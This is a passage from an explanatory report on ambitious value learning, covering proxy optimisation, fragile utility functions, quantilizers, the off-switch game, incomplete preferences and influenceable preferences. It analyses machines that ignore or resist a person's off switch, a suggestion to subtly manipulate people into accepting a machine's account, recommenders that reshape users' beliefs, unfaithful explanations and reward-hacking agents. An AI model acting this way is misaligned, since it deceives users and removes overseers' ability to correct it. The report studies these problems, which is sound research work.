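Armstrong accepts that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption. The method also depends on other choices, such as how much weight to give the person's wishes about her own preferences. Misplaced guilt could mislead the machine at the third step, just as it could mislead one that relied on regret.

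Maya's partial preferences are also hard to use in practice, because a machine has to work out which patterns in her brain stand for "cake" or "sleep". Armstrong suggests testing whether a pattern predicts the thing it is supposed to stand for. He thinks we might one day read such patterns with a much better brain scanner. Until then, researchers would have to rely on psychology and on what people say when they have little reason to lie.

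Extending preferences to new situations may be harder still. Armstrong gives the example of someone who prefers "natural" products. The word might mean little in a world with very different technology, so he suggests looking at what she associates with it, such as health, tradition and low pollution. One reader objected that he valued happy conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell which physical systems had them, and he doubted that standard machine learning could work this out for him. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet.

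Armstrong also expected people to reject a machine's account of what they really prefer simply because it came from a machine. He suggested having them help produce the account, and even raised the possibility of subtly manipulating them into accepting it if it seemed safe. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that his approach could lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

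### What language models have learned from human writing

A language model might supply the missing assumptions without anyone having to write them down. Novels, advice columns and court judgments are full of people explaining what others wanted and where they went wrong. A model that predicts such text well must have learned something about how people explain each other's behaviour. If we described Maya's midnight slice, its explanation would probably not be that she hates everything she does, since people hardly ever explain behaviour that way. Language models could therefore help exclude the most absurd explanations that fit her behaviour.

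In a simpler use of language models, Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch model released in 2020, to identify which of the five values each explanation in the energy survey mentioned. It reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the annotators. Two English models did about as well on translations.

The errors had a fairly small effect on the final rankings. Rankings based on the model's labels differed from those based on the annotators' labels by an average of 1.88, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 20 (completely opposite). By comparison, rankings based only on people's choices differed from those based only on their explanations by an average of 8. But the model that produced these labels had seen the same explanations in training, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

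Today's much more capable language models may well label the explanations better. But the two evaluators disagreed on more than half of their shared comparisons about what mattered most to people. When readers disagree like this, even a perfect model of human judgement could only predict each reader's answer, and someone would still have to decide whose judgement to use.

*New year, new research agenda post* makes a similar objection to learning values by imitating what people write about them, as in work by Jiang and colleagues (2021). Such a model might eventually learn the process that produces the text, and the post's author grants that this is "kind of like learning human values". But the model does not separate people's values from everything else that affects what they write, including ignorance and bias. For example, it might not endorse the steps that would lead to a cure for cancer,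 because people wouldn't know they were right.

We could ask the model about the cure and leave the steps to a system that understands medicine. This works when people can recognise a good outcome, as they can with a cure, but it is less useful for choosing between two very different cities or ways of life, because people may also misjudge the outcomes. The post's author accepts that clever questions might produce evaluations we would be happy with, or that we might use a model's internal states, but says we would also need to explain what the answers meant.

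The author's own proposal is to build many models of a person, each of which predicts what she does and specifies what she values. Initial rules would score the models, for example on accuracy and simplicity, and people would label some situations as good. The system would then revise the rules to fit the person's preferences about how others should model her. For example, a model in which a smoker wants cigarettes may predict his behaviour well, but he may want others to treat his smoking as an addiction rather than a true preference. The revised rules would then give less weight to his desire to smoke.

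Like Armstrong's method, this one uses a person's views about their own desires to identify mistakes. But the initial rules must already let the smoker's view of his addiction count against his craving. The author says one unsolved problem is how to choose which apparent preferences those rules should treat as biases.

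## Is a slightly wrong utility function safe to maximise?

Any utility function that a machine infers from people will contain errors, and how much they matter depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a machine scores every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and no score is off by more than 0.05. The outcome it ranks highest can be at most 0.1 worse than the truly best one, because the machine can overrate the first and underrate the second by at most 0.05 each. A function this accurate is safe to maximise, however powerful the machine is.

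Suppose a machine scores 999 out of 1,000 outcomes exactly right but gives the worst outcome a score of 1, higher than any other, when it should be 0. Its average error is only 0.001, but if it can bring about any outcome, it will choose the worst one.

IRL does not ensure the first kind of accuracy. Assuming the wrong discount rate or model of people's mistakes can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and human behaviour does not constrain the rewards for outcomes that no human action has produced. A powerful machine's highest-scoring option may well be among those outcomes.

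### When the function leaves something out

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. If a government judges schools by their test scores, for example, teachers may drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for machines with incomplete objectives.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that a person cares about, and she wants as much of each as possible. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine receives a proxy, a stand-in for her utility function that includes only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world to increase it. If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one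 were not, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. This raises both to about 7.1 and takes the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, overall utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It also fell in the end when the system maximised any other pair of the four.

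IRL can produce the same kind of omission. For example, a function that gives sunshine no value could explain all of Maya's drink choices. A machine that maximised this function and could affect the weather would give up all her sunshine for a slightly better cup of tea.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their condition, called compactness, applies to the set of states that the available resources allow and that give the person at least some chosen level of utility. It requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within this set, whatever level we choose. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. The condition fails if, for example, giving up one unit of the omitted attribute always yields a unit of something worth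 twice as much to her, so that she gains when the machine trades all of it away.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose someone cares equally about happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither can fall below zero, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone will end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the machine started with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximising the proxy makes things worse. It also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for those functions too.

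Neth suggests a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For example, a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes will end up publishing many versions of the same trivial paper, and no number of these makes up for the loss of significant research.

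Actual Balance plausibly holds in the world today, since most of the things we care about are well above their minimum and we would miss them badly. But Neth stresses that his results are about the long run. They don't show how soon the harm begins, and until then the proxy may do a lot of good.

### A function that prefers a train crash

Even a function that takes everything into account can be disastrous to maximise. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train a machine until its value function, g, is close to people's true value function, f, by some agreed test. They then release the machine, which optimises the world for g. As the machine's power, k, increases, the probability of states where g is close to its maximum approaches 1.

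Let η (the Greek letter eta) be some value below the best that people could get. Cross and colleagues call g η-catastrophic for f if

lim sup E[f(x)] ≤ η as k → ∞

for every way of optimising and every starting distribution over states. In other words, however the machine goes about it, unlimited power brings the expected value for people down to η or below. If η is the value of the worst state, g is simply catastrophic.

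The simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People want both trains to go straight on, and the trains crash if both turn.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine's function, g, is wrong about only one of the four states, a crash, but it gives that state the highest value. One way to optimise is to multiply the probability of each state by exp(k × g), where k is the optimisation power, and rescale so the probabilities add up to one. If all four states are equally likely at first, the chance of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to 70% at k = 10 and more than 99% at k = 50. If the machine used people's own values instead, k = 10 would reduce the chance of a crash to about 0.01%.

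In this version of the model, the test limits the share of states the machine can be wrong about. Cross and colleagues prove that if the world has finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic function can pass any test that allows an error about even one state. They construct such a function by giving the worst state a score of 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. Every extra switch on the railway doubles the number of states, so a railway with 20 switches has more than a million, and a function that is wrong about only one of them can be catastrophic.

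The result is less bleak if people consider more states perfect. Suppose they consider 99 out of 1,000 states perfect and give the others at least two different values. A catastrophic function must then be wrong about at least 100 states, because it has to underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test now allows small differences from people's values everywhere and larger ones in a small share of cases. However strict both limits are, a function that is catastrophic to maximise can still pass, because it can match people's values closely almost everywhere but have a very narrow spike at the worst state.

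They also consider a machine whose utility function includes every attribute people care about, and always increases with each, but trades them off differently than people do. A restaurant's purchasing system, for example, might maximise a function of both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Within a fixed budget, one such function leads the system to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. Maximising a function of this kind can lead to a state that people value at η or less if and only if such a state is on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Including every attribute does keep the machine on this frontier, so it never wastes resources that could have improved one attribute without reducing the others.

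Errors of this last kind are likely in IRL. The observer that misjudged how careful Maya was about health and money made such an error. Its function included both attributes with the right signs, but the trade-off between them was wrong.

### Would training find such a function?

Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. They say the spike in their proof isn't particularly natural and expect that, with a strict test, the most natural functions will be close to people's values. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible function. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, and a spike adds complexity. But how much simpler one function is than another depends on the programming language, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

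There is some evidence that ordinary training can produce functions that fail in this way. Tien and colleagues trained robots to maximise learned reward functions, and this led the robots into states where the learned rewards were badly wrong, even though nobody had placed a spike in the functions. Neth also cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who used reinforcement learning with a simplified model of reward and saw the true reward rise and then fall as optimisation continued.

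These failures were far from the worst possible outcomes, and the researchers could measure them because they knew the true reward. They suggest that we should expect some harmful errors in an inferred utility function, but they don't show how often such errors would be catastrophic. The test that Cross and colleagues assume is also stricter than any real one because it covers every possible state of the world, while researchers can test a real system only in situations they can create or think of.

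### Optimising less

If the danger comes from maximising an imperfect function, a machine could stop short of the maximum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing, in which a machine accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that an extreme plan can also be good enough. If we ask for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan the machine considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, and the machine would accept it.

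Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful method, the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution over actions that we trust, such as what a competent person might do, and works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by the utility function the machine has learned.
2. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, for example the top 10%.
3. Choose at random from that part, in the same proportions as the original distribution.

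With q = 1, the machine imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes close to choosing the best action in that distribution.

The safety guarantee follows from the third step. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. So if h(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

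MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the limits as 10 times the original harm for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. The machine doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose a human dispatcher at the railway junction sends both trains straight ahead 60% of the time, turns one of them almost all the rest of the time, and causes a crash one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the faulty function above ranks the crash first and going straight second. It picks at random from the top 10% of the dispatcher's distribution, which is made up of the 0.01% of cases that end in a crash and 9.99% in which both trains go straight. The quantilizer therefore sends both trains straight ahead 99.9% of the time and crashes them one time in 1,000, whereas a powerful maximiser would almost always crash them. It improves on the dispatcher's usual decisions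 but causes ten times as many crashes, which no railway would accept. The method is useful only if the trusted distribution is much safer than we need the machine to be.

According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly when they make many choices in a row. If a disaster requires ten particular steps, and the machine is up to 10 times as likely as a person to take each one, it is up to 10 billion times as likely to take all ten. A machine could avoid this by choosing among complete plans instead of single steps, but someone would then have to supply a trusted distribution over those plans.

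Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied what happens when a machine's score leaves out part of what its designers want. He found that quantilizers have the best guarantee when the omitted part can do only limited good, however much harm it might cause. If it can do unlimited good but only limited harm, either imitating people or maximising the score has a better guarantee. If both the good and the harm are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

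Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people playing three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but received a higher score the further right it was. A machine trained to maximise this score parked on the hill to the right. In another, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned so far that it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it would bounce forever. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. However, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two games and substantially better only with the hopping robot, and there only at q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so these results give little support to the theory, but they suggest that quantilizers can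 help without a guarantee.

A larger problem for ambitious value learning is that quantilizers stay close to what people already do. If a person would come up with a certain cure only once in a billion attempts, the machine needs a q of about one in a billion to choose it reliably, and its expected harm can then be up to a billion times that of the original distribution. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main difficulty. They want a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is still likely to solve the task, but this is hard to define. Such a distribution may exist for tasks people can nearly do already, but it is hard to see where one would come from for tasks far beyond human ability.

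### Letting a person decide

The other remedy is for the machine to remain uncertain about what people want, which is the second of Russell's three principles. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues used a simple game related to the assistance game to show why this might make a machine safer. A machine has a plan, and a person knows the plan's value to her, but the machine does not. The machine can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off.

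Suppose a machine estimates that its plan is worth between −40 and +60 to a person, with every value equally likely. Carrying out the plan is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets her decide and she is rational, she will allow the plan when its value is positive and stop it otherwise. The value is positive 60% of the time and averages 30 in those cases, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than acting without her decision, because she stops the plan in the other 40% of cases, where its value averages −20.

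A machine that cares only about her welfare therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without an instruction to obey it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this reason depends on the machine being uncertain about what she wants and on her being at least somewhat rational.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A machine that defers to people in order to learn from them may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at MIRI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose that after years of observation the machine estimates that carrying out a plan is worth between 9 and 11, and 10 on average. Letting a rational person decide is also worth 10 on average, because she would approve the plan at any value in that range. If asking takes even a minute of her time, the machine does better by going ahead without her.

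If the machine is right about the range, nothing has gone wrong. But suppose the plan is actually worth −40. When the person reaches for the switch, the machine concludes that she is making a mistake, because it gave no probability to a negative value. Taylor and colleagues write that uncertainty can counteract a machine's harmful incentives but does not eliminate them, and that the incentives return as soon as the machine is confidently wrong. In their example, a machine becomes convinced that people value only the sensation of pleasure, so it acquires resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

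More evidence might not prevent this. If Maya eats cake every night against her better judgment, a machine that assumes she usually chooses what is best for her will become more certain each night that she wants the cake. By the time she objects, it may be so certain that it gives her objection little weight.

Shah raises a related objection in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. A machine that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct will maximise their average, weighted by their probabilities:

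U(x) = p₁U₁(x) + p₂U₂(x) + …

Once the machine has all the information it could ever get, these probabilities stop changing. It is then maximising a single function again, with all the problems of maximising an imperfect one. The assistant that served decaf because it could not tell the two Mayas apart is a small example. It behaved exactly like an assistant that was certain of the average values, and if it was serving the second Maya, it was wrong every day.

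Russell also suggested that the machine should be averse to risk, so instead of maximising the average, it might choose the policy with the best result in the worst case. But the earlier bound on regret implies that this kind of caution achieves little if the machine can't rule out either a utility function or its reverse.

### Wrong priors, fallible people and private information

People also make mistakes with off switches. In the example with values between −40 and +60, suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, whatever the plan is worth. A wrong decision stops good plans and allows bad ones, which is worth −8 on average. Letting her decide is then worth

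18 × (1 − p) − 8 × p = 18 − 26p

Asking the person has a higher expected value than the 10 from going ahead, as long as she errs less than about 31% of the time. So a machine this uncertain should let even a fairly unreliable person decide. But if the machine believes the value is between 9 and 11, any chance of error makes asking worse than going ahead.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the resulting dilemma. A machine has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain about what she wants and knows that she is irrational. But if it is too uncertain, it will defer to her so often that it is safe but not much use, like a household robot that asks about every pizza topping.

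The machine's uncertainty depends on its prior, which its designers have to choose. Carey has shown in separate work on assistance games that errors in what designers build into a machine can remove its reason to follow a shutdown command. If the designers in the example assume that no plan of a certain kind can be worth less than 9, the machine starts with the confidence it would otherwise have reached only after years of observation, and nothing the person does can bring its estimate below 9.

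The original game also assumes that the person knows what the plan is worth. Suppose the machine has detected an extra benefit of 30 that she can't see and it can't explain. As far as she can tell, the plan is still worth between −40 and +60. Always carrying it out is worth 40 on average. If she decides, she will still stop 40% of the plans, and the average is 0.6 × (30 + 30) = 36. The machine therefore does better by ignoring her, even though she is perfectly rational and its goal is the same as hers.

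If the machine is right about the hidden benefit, she gains when it ignores her. But she can't tell a machine with better information from one that is wrong about the facts or about what she wants. This problem is likely to grow, because more capable machines will more often have information that people lack.

### What Russell's side can answer

A supporter of Russell's approach can agree that a fully informed machine stops asking for permission but deny that this is a problem. If the machine has correctly learned that a plan is worth between 9 and 11, it should carry it out, just as a good doctor doesn't ask permission to wash her hands. The danger is a machine that is certain and wrong, which Russell tries to prevent with a very broad prior.

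Even a slight doubt can be enough to make a machine ask a person before acting. Suppose it believes a plan has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Carrying out the plan is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 on average, while letting a rational person decide whether to go ahead is worth 9.9. The machine will ask even if asking reduces the value by 5. It will also treat an attempt to switch it off as strong evidence that the plan is worth −1,000, instead of as a mistake.

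I find this the best reply to Yudkowsky's argument, but it has limits. The machine has to remain uncertain after years of evidence that it may be misreading. If it gives the possible loss of 1,000 a probability of one in a million, that loss adds only 0.001 to the value of asking, and almost any drawback to asking would outweigh it. The prior must also include the truth. Even a machine that is unsure whether Maya prefers tea or coffee can't assign a probability to a value that its designers had no way to represent. And if the designers make the prior broad enough to include every conceivable disaster, they may get the machine that asks about pizza toppings.

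A second reply is that uncertainty was never meant to provide a function that is safe to maximise. Shah says in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that most researchers don't think it does, and that it is useful for other reasons. In the discussion below the post, he describes assistance games as a move away from machines that maximise an explicit utility function. The person and the machine together optimise some expected utility, but the machine on its own does not represent a function and maximise it. This makes the person's continued involvement part of the design, but the machine still needs a behavioural model to interpret what she does.

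A third reply is to keep correcting the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that people keep revising the proxy reward function as the world changes. In Neth's account of their method, the proxy at each stage includes the attribute to which the person's utility is currently most sensitive and the one to which it is least sensitive, relative to the resources each requires. The machine gives up some of the second to get more of the first and keeps everything else fixed. If compactness holds, this process leads to the best possible state.

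Neth objects that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. They would have to know how sensitive the person's utility is to every attribute in every state, and hold constant the attributes they aren't using, including those they can't measure. He considers a simpler version more practical, in which people let the machine maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when things start to get worse, and try again with a better one. People would then only need to know whether life is improving, not by how much.

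Even that can be hard to judge. The harm may appear years after the decision that caused it, or a natural disaster may make things worse while the machine is doing good. People also have to be able to switch the machine off. Neth accepts that it might resist, but thinks that getting it to accept being switched off is arguably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state of the world.

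## Do people have a utility function to learn?

So far, this report has assumed that people have a reward or utility function and that the difficulty is finding it. Skalse and Abate's theorems, for example, are about how far the inferred rewards can be from a person's true ones. If Maya has no true rewards, that distance is undefined.

### What the theorem requires

The usual reason for describing people with utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which derives utilities from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how much she likes Bangkok with the kind of gamble that Amin and Singh's experimenter used. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 75% chance of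 Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff.

This produces consistent numbers only if her preferences meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
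3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B in a lottery, with everything else the same, never makes the lottery worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if some utility function gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery she prefers. Her preferences determine everything about this function except its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. She doesn't have to calculate anything or have the function in her head.

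Critics have questioned every condition. Someone might prefer car A to car B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks, which violates transitivity. The standard defence of transitivity is that this person could pay for each trade from one car to the next and end up with the original car and less money. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for a chance of winning $10, which would violate continuity, but the same people cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

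The best-known problem for independence is the Allais paradox. In one choice, people can have $2,400 for certain, or draw one of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the other, they can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance in the second. If u is the utility of an amount of money, the first choice requires

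0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0)

and the second requires the opposite.

One reply is that winning nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain, because you would regret your choice. A utility function that includes regret can explain both choices. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that we could explain away any violation by redescribing the outcomes in this way. An observer using IRL would have to decide whether people care about regret or are making a mistake, and the two choices don't show which.

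### Do choices show what is good for people?

Economists have argued for decades about whether choices reveal what is good for people, and the same dispute applies to IRL. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Economists later used such preferences to judge welfare too, assuming that people are better off with what they choose.

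Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that people sometimes act out of what he called commitment. Someone may try to stop the torture of strangers because he thinks it is wrong, even if knowing about it doesn't make him personally worse off. His choice shows that he cares about stopping the torture, but not that stopping it is good for him. A utility function that covers everything people care about can include commitments, so Sen's argument is a weaker objection to ambitious value learning than to welfare economics.

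In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a weaker link between choice and welfare. On their criterion, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. They also let economists disregard choices people make while misperceiving their situation, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before stepping into the road. If Maya eats the cake on some nights and leaves it on others, the criterion ranks neither option above the other. We could get a ranking by disregarding the nights she was tired, but we would first have to show that tiredness leads her to choose badly.

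Whether preferences are complete also depends on how economists define preference. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds automatically, because people have to choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Preferences may then be incomplete, because people may have to choose between two options without having made such a judgement.

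### When neither option is better

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a person who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which they call a preferential gap. If she did find them equally good, an extra $100 for emigrating would make her prefer to emigrate, but with a preferential gap she would still prefer neither.

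Spizzirri (2026) goes further in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for a machine to learn, and the utility function it is meant to estimate in an assistance game doesn't exist. The machine's uncertainty doesn't help, because it covers only which utility function the person has, not whether she has one.

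Berlin's view is controversial, but experiments support the more modest claim that some preferences are incomplete. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) studied choices between monetary gambles. About 40% of participants occasionally said that they had no preference of either kind, and an indirect method found signs of incompleteness in up to 98%. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half the participants in another experiment behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and that mistakes could not explain the pattern.

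*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) is more encouraging for defenders of utility functions. Participants could select several options from a menu, and models with stable preferences, which could include ties or gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well. However, all three experiments used simple laboratory choices, and gaps may be more common when people choose between freedom and security.

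Defenders can accept that preferences are incomplete and still represent them mathematically. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences that meet the other standard conditions correspond to a set of utility functions U instead of a single one:

p is at least as good as q ⇔ the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U

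Suppose Maya has two job offers, one with good pay and one near her family. Her set contains two utility functions. One values the well-paid job at 10 and the job near her family at 6, and the other reverses these values, so neither job is better on both functions. A pay rise that adds 0.5 to the well-paid job's value on each function makes it better than before, but still not better than the job near her family on both. A machine that was unsure which function was hers would average the two. It would value both jobs at 8 before the rise, and would recommend the well-paid job afterwards by 8.5 to 8.

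Standard data would hide the gap. If we could make Maya choose many times, she might take each job half the time, with or without the rise. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 and the average values would predict that she takes the well-paid job 62% of the time after the rise. To fit the data, an observer would have to lower β and treat her as careless. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational, and criticises AI developers for collecting preference data without letting people say that two options are incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioural data cannot reveal a person's values in such cases. That claim may be too strong, since small bonuses can provide evidence of a gap, but people choose careers too rarely to test this properly.

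Some decision theorists would say Maya is irrational, because the gaps in her preferences leave her open to exploitation. She could swap the well-paid job with the rise for the one near her family, then swap that for the well-paid job without the rise. She would have no objection to either swap, but would end up worse off than she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Elliott Thornley, who points out that she can avoid this by refusing any offer worse than something she has already given up. Many decision theorists therefore require only that a person could fill in the gaps without contradicting herself.

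It is harder to say how a machine should act on a set of functions. Spizzirri objects that it must eventually act, and must then weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. But if neither job is better, choosing either one is not an error that further learning could correct. A common rule excludes an option only if another is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. Arbitrary choices matter more when the machine has great influence. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a system that always fills gaps in people's preferences in the same way could steer them towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference.

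### Preferences that a machine can change

Standard IRL also assumes that what a person wants doesn't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption. It replaces the single reward function of an MDP with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ, and the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

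In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Suppose the system maximizes Bob's total reward, with each step scored as Bob judges it at the time. The first conspiracy theory is worth −100, each later one is worth 100, and showing him nothing is worth 0. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gives a total of 100, so the system does it. Bob as he is now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but the converted Bob would want it always to show them, so no policy is best for both.

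Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can irreversibly change the first to the second and the outcome of every action is certain. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average reward after it would be higher than the best average without it. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait, for example, pleases people immediately but makes them trust the system less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it.

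Optimizing for the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that optimizes for this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would later rate that life at −10 per step.

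They compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count, and find problems with all of them:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The machine gains by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Everything the person wanted earlier is ignored |
| Those the person has at the start | The machine may prevent a change of mind |
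| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine has no reason to help the person develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | The machine may be able to do very little |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait remains attractive, and the machine is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
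| All possible ones, each of which must favour the machine's policy over inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

A utility function over whole histories can include what Bob wanted at every moment, so changing preferences don't violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. But Carroll and colleagues argue that adding θ to the description of the state doesn't determine which Bob should judge the history. They are cautiously optimistic that machines can make acceptable trade-offs, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. However, they doubt that there is any definitive account of what would be optimal.

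### Functions built on old categories

People also acquire new concepts after a machine has learned their values. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asks how to update a utility function defined over N dimensions when the agent discovers that the world has N + 1. Suppose a machine learned that a message from her sister is worth 5 to Maya, at a time when only her sister could have written one. Software can now imitate her sister's writing. The old function has no variable for who wrote the message, so it assigns 5 to an imitation too.

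Spizzirri argues that AI systems will themselves cause such changes. For example, designers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If the system later learns to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful, and the training didn't distinguish the two. Similarly, consent might once have meant that a user said yes, but a system that builds emotional rapport with users could get them to say yes to things they would otherwise have refused.

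Spizzirri agrees that updating the function is the right direction but doubts that retraining is enough, because people would express their new preferences in old concepts. The examples suggest a less pessimistic view, since we can describe the difference between clear and faithful explanations in ordinary words, and people who have noticed it could tell a machine which kind they want. The more serious danger is that nobody notices such a difference in time. A machine that sends Maya thousands of imitation messages will score well on its own function, and she may not find out that her sister stopped writing.

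Another reply is to define utility over complete physical histories of the world, which already contain every distinction anyone might later draw, so the function would never need new dimensions. But Maya has never judged physical histories as such, so a machine would have to work out how her concepts apply to them, including in cases she hasn't thought about.

### Adding up different people

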